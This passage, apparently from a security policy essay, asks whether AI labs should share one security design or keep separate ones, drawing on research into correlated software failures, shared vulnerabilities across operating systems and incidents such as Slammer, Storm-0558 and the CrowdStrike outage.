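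In a later paper, *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) calculated how long good defences last when many people attack them. A defender who stops 99% of attempts has less than a 1% chance of stopping all of the first 459. A defender who stops 99.9% has a 63% chance of stopping all 459, and that chance falls below 1% only at the 4,608th attempt. They also compared a small firm that stops 75% of attacks with a large provider that stops 99.9%. If the small firm would face one attack on its own, it is safer with the provider only if the provider faces no more than 287 attacks.

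These calculations count every phishing email as an attempt. Serious campaigns against AI labs are much rarer, so thresholds in the hundreds have little relevance to them, but even a handful of campaigns can affect the comparison. Suppose that in the first example each of the five separate labs faces one campaign a year, and that under a common design all five campaigns target the same defences. If each campaign has an independent 10% chance of success, the yearly risk is 41% rather than 10%, and any success breaches all five labs. The break-even value of H then falls from 5.5 to about 1.3. Assuming a 10% risk for a shared design is therefore reasonable only if that figure includes every attacker the design attracts.

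Even if every lab used a different security design, an attacker would need few exploits. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out that if three or four sets of software run 90% of the world's machines, one exploit for each puts that 90% at risk, however many other flaws exist. By the same reasoning, an attacker would need at most five exploits to breach five labs. A state that will spend up to $1 billion on one operation, the top of RAND's scale, might pay for all of them, and AI could make them cheaper.

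### How much a second breach adds

The 5.5 break-even is calculated as if losing one lab were as bad as losing four. A more careful method is to estimate the total harm for each possible number of breached labs and weight it by the probability of that number. If every breach adds the same harm, correlation does not matter and only the average risk counts. The five separate labs in the first example average a 14% risk, so in that case a shared design at 10% is better. Correlation lowers the expected harm if each further breach adds less harm than the one before, and raises it if each adds more.

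The next table shows expected annual harm, as a percentage of the worst case, for the same five labs under four patterns of harm. The shared design is at its original 10%.

| Pattern of harm | Separate designs | Shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, where the first stolen model does all the damage | 54.5% | 10% |
| Each breached lab adds a fifth of the worst case | 14% | 10% |
| Outage, where working labs can take on 25% more customers | 3.9% | 10% |
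| Tampering, which does damage only if it reaches three labs | 1.6% | 10% |

The outage row assumes that each lab serves a fifth of all customers and has a quarter more capacity than it needs. If one lab goes down, the other four can serve its customers. If two go down, a quarter of all customers lose service, and each further failure cuts off another quarter. In the tampering row, users compare the answers of all five models and accept the majority answer, so an attacker has to alter three models. Separate designs do better in both cases, even though their average risk is higher.

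For theft, the choice between shared and separate designs depends heavily on how much harm each theft after the first adds. Suppose these later thefts all do the same amount of harm. In this example, separate designs are better only if each later theft does more than 1.8 times as much harm as the first, which is hard to believe when the labs' models are close in ability.

Later thefts can add more risk if different groups commit them, since one model held by two hostile groups is more dangerous than two models held by one. But the second group could rob the same lab as the first, so the number of thieves matters more than the number of labs. Later thefts of training methods can also add more, because each lab has found different ways to make models better or cheaper, and a thief who can combine five labs' methods may end up ahead of all of them. The fifth such theft could be worth as much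 as the first.

An unbreached lab can take on customers after an outage at another lab and help check suspect models after tampering, but it is much less help after a theft of model weights. It still has its own methods and whatever it is training next, so if it is well ahead of the other labs, or soon will be, it can leave the thief with an ageing model. If it is only level with the lab that lost its weights, its main remaining value is that nobody has stolen its methods too.

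Some evidence suggests that harm rises steeply when many organisations suffer together. Geer and colleagues cite data showing that security incidents involving several parties cost disproportionately more than incidents at one. They also describe the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that translated web addresses for others, which disrupted some 69 internet companies at once. This evidence mostly concerns interruption and cleanup, so we can infer little from it about stolen model weights.

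### Downtime as a queue

*Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) models the time a firm's computers spend out of service, a harm that grows faster than the number of failures. The firm can run one software configuration on all its computers or divide them between two. An attack may exploit a flaw in the first configuration, a flaw in the second, or a flaw common to both. Failed computers wait for the firm's staff to repair them, so many failures at once create a long queue.

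Chen, Kataria and Krishnan use a beta-binomial distribution to model how many vulnerable computers fail in an attack. The chance of failure varies from one attack to the next, so some attacks bring down many computers and others few. With 100 vulnerable computers and a 10% average chance of failure, an average of 10 fail per attack. The standard deviation is 3 computers if failures are independent, but 21 if the correlation between any two computers' failures is 0.5.

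Their formula for expected failures implies that splitting a firm's computers equally between two configurations doesn't change the average number that fail over time, if attackers target both configurations equally often. Each damaging attack brings down Nπ/(2 − s) computers on average, where N is the number of computers, π is the average chance that a vulnerable one fails, and s is the share of attacks on one configuration that also work on the other. That is fewer than the Nπ that fail when all the machines are alike, but the firm is open to attacks on both configurations, so damaging attacks arrive 2 − s times as often.

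Suppose a firm has 100 computers and can give them all one configuration or split them between two. Each configuration faces ten attacks a year, two of which are common to both, and each attack has a 50% chance of bringing down any computer it affects. With one configuration, the firm suffers 10 attacks a year that each bring down 50 machines on average, while with two it suffers 18 that each bring down about 28. The firm loses an average of 500 machines a year in both cases.

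Diversity still helps, because fewer computers fail at once. If ten computers fail together and one technician needs an hour to fix each, the last one is down for ten hours and the total downtime is 55 hours. If they fail on ten different days, the total is 10 hours. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, which covers the same kind of model, argues that mixing software therefore lowers the expected loss, so even a firm indifferent to risk should consider it. The paper contrasts this with insurance and share portfolios, where spreading risk leaves the expected loss unchanged and appeals only to people who dislike risk.

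This result holds only if attackers target the two configurations at comparable rates. A firm that adds a much more heavily attacked product may do worse than if it had stayed uniform. The benefit also shrinks as the two products share more flaws. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* (2017) extends the research to how best to distribute products with shared flaws.

For AI labs, Chen, Kataria and Krishnan's model suits outages best. A stopped service can be back within hours, and engineers who know a shared design might even repair five labs that use it faster than five labs with unfamiliar designs. Repairs cannot undo the theft of model weights. The model also ties attack rates to market share, which is reasonable for one firm among thousands, but if all the frontier labs adopted the same design, their decision would itself change what attackers work on.

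### Simulated attacks on a company network

Downtime shows diversity at its best. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, tested it against an intruder who spreads through a network, and found that it often made no difference. (The two lead authors named Chen are different people.)

Chen and colleagues simulated a company with three servers and ten groups of 200 ordinary computers. Each ordinary computer had four applications, which called functions in software libraries and the operating system. In most runs, each piece of software had a 20% chance of containing a flaw. The attacker started outside, broke into 20% of the machines that offered a way in, and then used each captured machine to reach others along permitted connections. They measured the fraction of applications and operating systems that the attacker controlled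 at the end, averaged over 100 runs.

Adding a second product helped only if it was less likely to have a flaw than the first. When half the computers moved from an operating system with a 20% chance of a flaw to one with a 40% chance, the compromised share of applications rose from 36.9% to 45.1%. When half moved from a browser with a 40% chance of a flaw to one with a 20% chance, the share fell slightly, from 40.8% to 38.9%. In both cases, the mixed network's compromised share was between those of the two uniform networks.

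In the next case, every piece of software had ten independently written versions. If the versions were as flawed as the original, and the attacker could exploit the same fraction of all flaws, the final damage was about the same as with one version. Ten versions have ten times as many chances of a flaw, so an attacker who can exploit a fixed fraction of flaws can exploit more of them. With diverse software, damage grew smoothly with the attacker's ability, whereas in the uniform network it jumped suddenly. Diverse software with a 20% chance of a flaw suffered 1.5 times the damage of a monoculture with a 10% chance.

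Chen and colleagues found 39% less damage when applications, libraries and operating systems were all diversified than in the monoculture. This isn't strong support for diversity, because the improvement comes from assuming better software. They gave the diverse software a 10% chance of a flaw and the uniform software 20%, and let the attacker exploit every flaw. Their earlier runs had shown that diversity makes no difference against such an attacker when software quality is equal.

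Diversity helped when the attacker had a limited number of exploits. Each version had a 20% chance of a flaw, so about two in ten were flawed, and an attacker with two exploits for each type of software could exploit both. Going from one version to ten therefore brought no significant gain. With 100 versions, about 20 were flawed, and two exploits covered only a tenth of them. Most of the improvement came between 20 and 60 versions. An attacker who could exploit everything still did the same damage in the end, but needed almost ten times as many exploits when each of two operating systems had ten versions. This extra effort was smaller when versions shared flaws.

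Five labs with five designs are near the bottom of that range, where variety gave little protection. The automated diversity that the Air Force's advisers proposed can produce hundreds of versions without hundreds of design teams. For designs built by hand, the quality of the designs matters more than how many there are, and a common design with half the flaws of the separate ones would have done better in these simulations.

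Average damage, though, is the same whether an attacker compromises the whole network in one run out of five or a fifth of it in every run, and that difference matters for labs. The measure treats each compromised machine as equally harmful, so it can't show the advantage of diversity when losing everything is especially bad, or the advantage of a common design when the first loss does most of the harm. Chen and colleagues also left out insiders and any response by defenders after the break-in, assumed that nobody could take over a firewall, and built their network from rules of thumb rather than from a real company's software.

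### Whether labs would choose the better arrangement

When each lab decides alone, the result may not be best for the group. Neti and colleagues modeled this problem as a game between two computer owners whose machines have the same software flaw. An attacker has just exploited the flaw, and each owner can keep the software or pay to switch. The best result is for one owner to switch and the other to stay, because they then no longer share a flaw and only one pays. But each would rather the other switched.

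If they can't coordinate, and each chooses at random with odds that give neither a reason to change strategy, each stays with probability (s + w)/(2s). Here s is the cost of sharing a flaw and w is the cost of switching. If switching costs half as much as sharing, each stays with probability 75%. Both then stay 56% of the time, although either could have avoided the shared flaw by switching, at half the cost. Neti and colleagues concluded that offering people a choice of software is not enough without some coordination. They had in mind ordinary consumer machines of equal value. A few labs that know each other could agree on who will switch, though they would still have to settle who pays.

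Nagaraj and Lee find a similar shortfall in prevention when a breach at one organisation can spread to others. Each organisation counts only its own losses, so it spends less on prevention than would be best for the group, and the gap grows with the number of others it could harm. The same reasoning applies to a lab that finds a flaw in a component all five labs use, because it pays the full cost of removing the component but gets only part of the benefit.

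## Experiments on whether separately built systems fail separately

In the formulas, the chance of losing several labs at once depends on how much of the risk the labs share. Labs with different engineers can still share risk, because two teams that never meet can make the same mistake. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly by studying N-version programming, a technique from aviation and other safety-critical fields. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voting program accepts the majority's answer.

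Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on each result, in 1978. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, a majority fails about three times in a million. Some enthusiasts thought the individual programs would therefore hardly need testing.

The experiments also recorded how often a case that defeated one program defeated another. This is similar to asking whether an exploit that works against one AI lab would work against four others with separate security designs, although the labs would not vote on anything.

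### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment is from 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write their own version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked them against 15 geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could consult any reference book but not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

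They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

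Having two universities made little difference, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both. About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways that three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

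Voting among diverse versions still helped a great deal. A single version failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on only about one case in a million. The independence formula would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

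### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They called the programming casual, the acceptance tests too few and the task too small. They also pointed to their own study of six versions, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

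In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs can have different errors in unrelated parts of the code and still fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not reported how often that happened. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, so its versions had less room to differ.

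The most persuasive part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The team collected 20 programs from four universities using methods close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent. The critics may still have been right that stricter methods would reduce shared failures, but they had no experiment to show it. One remaining weakness is that all these programmers were students. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, or they might share more because they have read the same textbooks and follow the same standard practice.

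Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one program, and they did not reject N-version programming as such. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, where independence matters most, because the failures are too rare to observe. The same problem applies to AI labs. If a flaw shared by every lab has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exploited in a year, several years without an exploit provide almost no evidence about whether the flaw exists.

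### Why teams that never meet make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained the pattern mathematically. For each possible input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would get it wrong. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

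If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true, so separately written programs tend to fail together.

Suppose two teams write programs for the same task without any contact. One input in 100 is difficult, and 10% of programmers write code that fails on it, while nobody's code fails on the other inputs. Each program then fails once in 1,000 uses. Both fail together once in 10,000 uses, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent.

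Eckhardt and Lee also considered a case where difficulty varied more gradually across inputs, using a pattern they thought plausible but had not measured. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it took 17. If more than half of all programmers would get some inputs wrong, adding versions can make the majority vote less reliable. They also showed that greater skill does not solve the problem, because even rare failures can occur on the same few inputs.

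For AI labs, the equivalent of a difficult input is a security task that most engineers find hard, such as checking untrusted data or tracking who may access what. Five labs will probably be weakest in some of the same places, even if each hires excellent people.

Teams can reduce shared failures by using deliberately different methods, because an input that is hard under one method may be easy under another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to this case. It replaces the variance in the formula with a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so in theory two programs built with different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For example, if the one input in 100 that defeats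 some teams using the first method never defeats teams using the second, and vice versa, the two programs never fail together.

Labs that design their defences separately may all choose the same well-regarded approach, producing five designs with the same weak points. To get the benefit that Littlewood and Miller describe, the labs would have to agree to use different methods, which takes coordination just as a common design does.

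Such an agreement has drawbacks. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, who catch each other's misunderstandings about what the aircraft needs. Labs that stopped discussing their designs with each other in order to keep them distinct would lose a similar safeguard. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in systems built with such diversity, but the published data were too sparse to show whether spending the same money on a single version would have done more good.

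Labs could also share one design and vary how they check it. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* mentions an experiment in which different procedures for finding software faults complemented each other better than they would have if each had missed faults independently. It also warns that the two best attack detectors may not make the best pair, because both may miss the same attacks.

### Random tests and deliberate attackers

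Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidents. Knight and Leveson drew their test cases at random, so a flaw that two programs shared caused failures only when a case happened to trigger it. An attacker looks for such cases and can use one repeatedly. Against attackers, then, whether any input defeats both systems matters more than how often they fail together by chance.

Knight and Leveson's table of joint failures gives a rough idea of how often their programs shared weaknesses. In 36 of the 90 pairs made up of one flawed program from each university (40%), at least one of the million test cases made both programs fail. One Virginia program failed on 71 cases, and two of the California programs failed on all 71 of them. An attacker who found any of those cases could have used it to break all three programs.

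The other 60% of pairs shared no failing case, so an attacker would have needed a separate flaw for each program. But 40% is a minimum, since a random search can miss inputs that an attacker would find by studying the code. The failures were also wrong answers to a geometry problem, and most wrong answers do not let anyone into a system. Partial overlap is therefore realistic, but the 40% figure can't be used as an estimate for labs.

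### How attackers got past automated diversity

The automated diversity that the Air Force's advisers wanted to add to a common desktop leaves the same flaw in every copy of a program, so its value depends entirely on how well the random variation holds up. Even slight variation can be effective against accidents. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose machines ran two copies of identical software in slightly different states. The machines survived 82% of the failures that software caused. In another experiment, whenever a program from the 1986 study failed, researchers ran it again with slightly altered data. The second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

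Attackers can keep trying until the conditions suit them. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested a web server on a 32-bit Linux system that loaded its code at a random place in memory. There were only about 65,000 possible places, and the server replaced each process that crashed after a wrong guess, so the researchers could keep guessing. They got in after 216 seconds on average. Choosing a new place after every guess would only have doubled the expected number of attempts.

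Modern 64-bit systems have too many possible memory locations for this kind of guessing to be practical. In *Hacking Blind* (2014), Bittau, Belay and colleagues broke into 64-bit servers with fewer than 4,000 requests and without a copy of the program they were attacking. The servers kept the same memory layout each time they restarted after a crash, so the researchers could work it out piece by piece. A lab that wrote its own software and kept the code secret would not have been safe from this method if its servers restarted in the same way.

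Both attacks caused large numbers of crashes. Randomisation is therefore most useful to a lab that chooses a new memory arrangement at every restart and treats repeated crashes as a break-in attempt. It does not protect against a mistake in a program's logic, such as a missing check on who may download a file, because an attacker can exploit the mistake in the same way wherever the code sits in memory.

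### Programs written by language models

N-version programming remained rare largely because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try it again. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes as each other, as well as whether human teams do. Labs may be building their defences with a handful of models trained on much the same text.

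In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
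|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Cases expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting reduced their failures less, by a factor of about 3 compared with about 17 for the students' programs. Even the factor of 3 overstates the benefit, because one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures and two good programs could always outvote it. Without that program, the average version failed about 173 times, not far above the 131 failures under majority voting among three versions.

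One geometric mistake explains most of the rest. Many of the agents checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by testing the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents. When two of the three programs in a group shared it, the wrong answer won the vote. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the others failed about 416 times each on average, nearly as often as a typical flawed program on its own.

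A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), had 12 models, most of them weaker, solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Among programs that passed a few basic tests, two-thirds of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. The share was even higher on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, which is discouraging because attackers often try such inputs.

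Nogueira and colleagues also compared ways of creating variety. They measured the improvement from having five programs vote, as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The share was 24% for programs from one model and 44% for programs from different models. Changing the programming language helped less, and rewording the instructions hardly helped. A lab that asks one model for five different designs should therefore expect them to be much less varied than their code looks. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of them contained the same underlying mistake.

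It is unclear whether better models will fail in more similar ways. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a test question wrong, more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. The two studies measured different things, so both results may hold. Neither tested today's strongest models.

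The 2025 study also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any link between the models. Labs that choose different suppliers to avoid sharing flaws may not know how closely related the suppliers' models are.

None of these studies measured flaws that an attacker could exploit, so they can't show how many flaws two labs' AI-written defences would share. They suggest that the overlap would be smaller if each lab used its own model than if they all used the same one, but still well above chance. The students in 1986 made some of the same mistakes despite having different teachers and work experience, and models trained on much of the same public code probably differ less than those students did.

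Labs can get more from different models by using them to look for flaws instead of to vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a group of models on legal questions, and when several were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of that is luck, because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer. But in a security review, one model that finds a real flaw is enough if somebody investigates its warning even when the other 14 find nothing. Staff would then have more false alarms to check.

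## What vulnerability records and large failures show

Public records of security flaws are more relevant to labs than wrong answers to test problems, because each entry describes a weakness that an attacker could use and lists the products that contain it. Researchers can use these records to count how often two products that do the same job shared a flaw.

### Shared flaws in 11 operating systems

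Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, made this count for 11 server operating systems: three versions of Windows, three of Linux, three from the BSD family and two of Solaris. Of the more than 44,000 entries they used from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, 2,563 concerned these systems. After reading those entries, they dropped 293 that were vague, disputed or repeated, leaving 2,270 flaws reported between 1994 and 2011.

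They treated a flaw as shared if its entry listed more than one of the 11 systems, and assumed that a single exploit would then work on all of them. This assumption is cautious because an attacker may have to adapt the exploit to each system. They also repeated the count for a server with no extra applications that an attacker could reach only over a network.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in each, full installation | Shared, full installation | Shared, stripped-down server |
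|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 6 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 | 0 |

The number of flaws two operating systems shared depended mostly on whether they came from the same family. Windows 2003 had 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008, while systems from different families had few in common. Stripping down the servers roughly doubled the number of pairs with no shared flaws, to about a third of the 55 possible pairs.

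Only seven flaws affected four or more of the stripped-down systems. The three that affected five or six were all in code for basic internet protocols, which every system has to include. That fits the Air Force workshop's view that a standard is a kind of monoculture. Two of those three flaws could only disrupt a service, while three of the flaws that affected four systems were more dangerous because they let an outsider take control.

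Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past overlap in flaws predicts future overlap. Using only records from 2000 to 2009, they picked four systems with few shared flaws: OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003. Over the next two years, full installations of these four had two flaws in common. A similar set chosen for stripped-down servers had none. Labs that want different designs could choose components this way, instead of assuming that products from different companies have different flaws.

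### What the database leaves out

The database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported. A state that discovers a zero-day keeps it secret, so the flaws that worry labs most are missing. The percentages still hold if hidden flaws are shared as often as reported ones, but nobody knows whether they are. Researchers also pay less attention to less popular systems, so two systems may look independent because few people have examined one of them. Garcia and colleagues acknowledged these limits and added that whoever reports a flaw may not have checked which other systems contain it, so the true overlap could be higher or lower.

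The database lists the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as a separate product, so a search for Ubuntu or Red Hat can miss flaws in the kernel that both use. In *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019) studied six operating systems from 2012 to 2017 and added the kernel's flaws to each Linux system that contained them. The kernel flaws made up about 40% of the total for the three Linux systems. Ubuntu shared 330 flaws with Novell's version of Linux, about four-fifths of Novell's total. Gorbenko and colleagues concluded that the earlier results needed further checking.

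The finding about unrelated families has held up better. In the same data, Windows shared no flaws with the other five systems. However, *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018), which used records from 1999 to 2016, found that Windows 7 and Mac OS X 10.5 shared 8.1% of their flaws, while Ubuntu 14.04 and Debian 8.0 shared 20.8%.

The kernel matters for AI labs because nearly all large computing clusters run Linux. Using a measure similar to the one described earlier, Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, calculated that the effective number of operating systems on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2013 was about 1.27, even lower than the 1.39 for desktop computers. Two labs that chose different versions of Linux for their clusters would still share most of the kernel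 and its flaws.

Varying the operating system also does nothing about flaws in the program that runs on it. Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, note that services built to survive the failure of some of their servers often run the same program on all of them. They had language models rewrite three such programs and varied up to 65% of the code. In a separate trial, the models removed three real flaws from code they were rewriting without being told about them. Vogel and colleagues leave open whether different models write code that fails independently.

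### More systems, more ways to steal

Gorbenko and colleagues also used the records to compare theft, tampering and outage. They imagined a service that runs on several Linux systems and compares their answers. With three systems, the service keeps running if any one of them works, and gives correct answers if any two are sound. But each system holds all the data, so a thief needs to break into only one. The table gives the number of flaws that an attacker could use over a network for each type of attack.

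| Systems in use | To stop the service | To falsify its answers | To steal its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu alone | 496 | 335 | 336 |
| Red Hat alone | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Novell alone | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| Novell and Red Hat | 46 | 91 | 329 |
| All three | 24 | 99 | 577 |

Moving from Novell alone to all three systems removes 83% of the flaws that could stop the service, but it multiplies the flaws that could leak data almost sixfold. These records of real products follow the same pattern as the formulas for labs. The counts are not probabilities, though. For example, an attacker who already has an exploit for Novell gains nothing from the extra flaws in Ubuntu.

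Much of the increase comes from adding worse systems to a better one. On an average day in the six years, Ubuntu had 48 catalogued flaws awaiting a fix and Solaris had eight. But Ubuntu's developers fixed flaws fastest in 2017, in 34 days on average, while Apple took 225 days for its server system. Most of the companies fixed severe flaws no faster than minor ones. These figures probably overstate the delays, because they count from when a flaw gets a catalogue number, which can be before the public learns of it. Still, the differences are large for established products with professional developers, and separate designs at five labs could easily differ as much.

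### Three failures of shared systems

Overlap in a database shows what could fail together. Three well-known incidents show what happened when widely shared systems did fail.

| | Slammer (2003) | Storm-0558 (2023) | CrowdStrike (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Spread, causing outages | Theft | Outage |
| What the victims shared | Microsoft's SQL database software | Microsoft's login system | CrowdStrike's security software on Windows |
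| Reach | At least 75,000 computers | 22 organisations and more than 500 people | About 8.5 million computers |
| Speed | 90% of vulnerable computers in 10 minutes | At least six weeks of access | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the update |
| Attacker | Unknown | A group linked to China | None |

**Slammer** fitted into a single 404-byte packet. It overran a fixed space in the database program's memory, took control of the computer, and sent copies of itself to random internet addresses as fast as the connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) found that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm's traffic clogged networks, which put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights, although the worm did not steal or delete anything.

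A greater variety of database software would have reduced the number of victims, but it would hardly have given defenders time to react. The worm chose addresses at random, so with half as many vulnerable computers, infections would at first have doubled about every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. Microsoft had well under half of the database market, so a limit of half, like the one Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems, would have changed nothing. Owners could have prevented the outbreak by installing the fix that was already available.

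In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls **Storm-0558** stole email from US officials. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's login system uses to stamp the digital passes that prove who a user is. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and failed to retire it. Because of a separate error, its business email service also accepted passes stamped with this key, so the group could open government mailboxes without a password. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the theft, reported that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft could not tell the board how the group got the key.

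This key could not have opened the mailboxes of an agency that used another email provider. The thieves could have opened far more mailboxes than they did, but they chose the ones they wanted. A common login system for AI labs would give a thief the same choice. The theft was a trust attack in the workshop's terms, and it shows that one misplaced act of trust can endanger everyone who uses a shared design.

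But agencies that ran their own email servers would not necessarily have been safer. In early 2021, attackers used zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange Server software to break into tens of thousands of organisations that ran it themselves, while Microsoft's hosted service was unaffected. Those organisations had separate staff and machines, but their software had the same flaws. The board also found that other large cloud companies took precautions that Microsoft did not, such as replacing keys automatically and often. A shared login system with those precautions would have been much harder to break into.

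Microsoft missed the theft, but one customer, the State Department, caught it because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Labs with a common design could also catch attacks that others miss if each monitored its systems in its own way.

**The CrowdStrike failure** came from a routine update, not an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out the update to its security software, which runs deep inside Windows. The update made the program look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20, so it read memory it should not have touched and crashed the computer. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. According to Microsoft, the update affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but these included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that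 the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

Diversity would have helped most here. CrowdStrike's customers on Mac and Linux were unaffected, and a company that had protected half of its Windows computers with another product would have kept that half running. Sending each update to a small group of computers first, as CrowdStrike did afterwards, was a cheaper remedy. All the computers still run the same software, but they don't all receive a mistake at once. Labs with a common design could stagger their updates too, although the labs that updated last would wait longer for a fix when attackers were already using a flaw.

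Better upkeep, such as installing a fix, retiring a key or testing an update on a few machines, would have prevented or limited all three failures. That partly supports the argument for a single design run by experts. But Microsoft and CrowdStrike had plenty of money and expert staff, and still made basic mistakes. Labs that pool their resources will not automatically get careful maintenance.

### How intrusions begin

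Two annual reports now provide some of the figures that the Air Force's advisers lacked when they judged configuration mistakes to be the main danger. The telecoms company Verizon bases its report on breach data from many organisations, and the 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on targeted attacks that Mandiant, which Google owns, investigated in 2025.

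| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Used stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deceived somebody by phone | No figure here | 11% |
| Deceived somebody by email | No figure here | 6% |
| Used access from an earlier break-in | No figure here | 10% |

The Verizon figures come from eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), and the Mandiant figures come from SecurityWeek and Google. Exploited flaws have led Mandiant's list for six straight years. In Verizon's data, they rose from 20% the year before and overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

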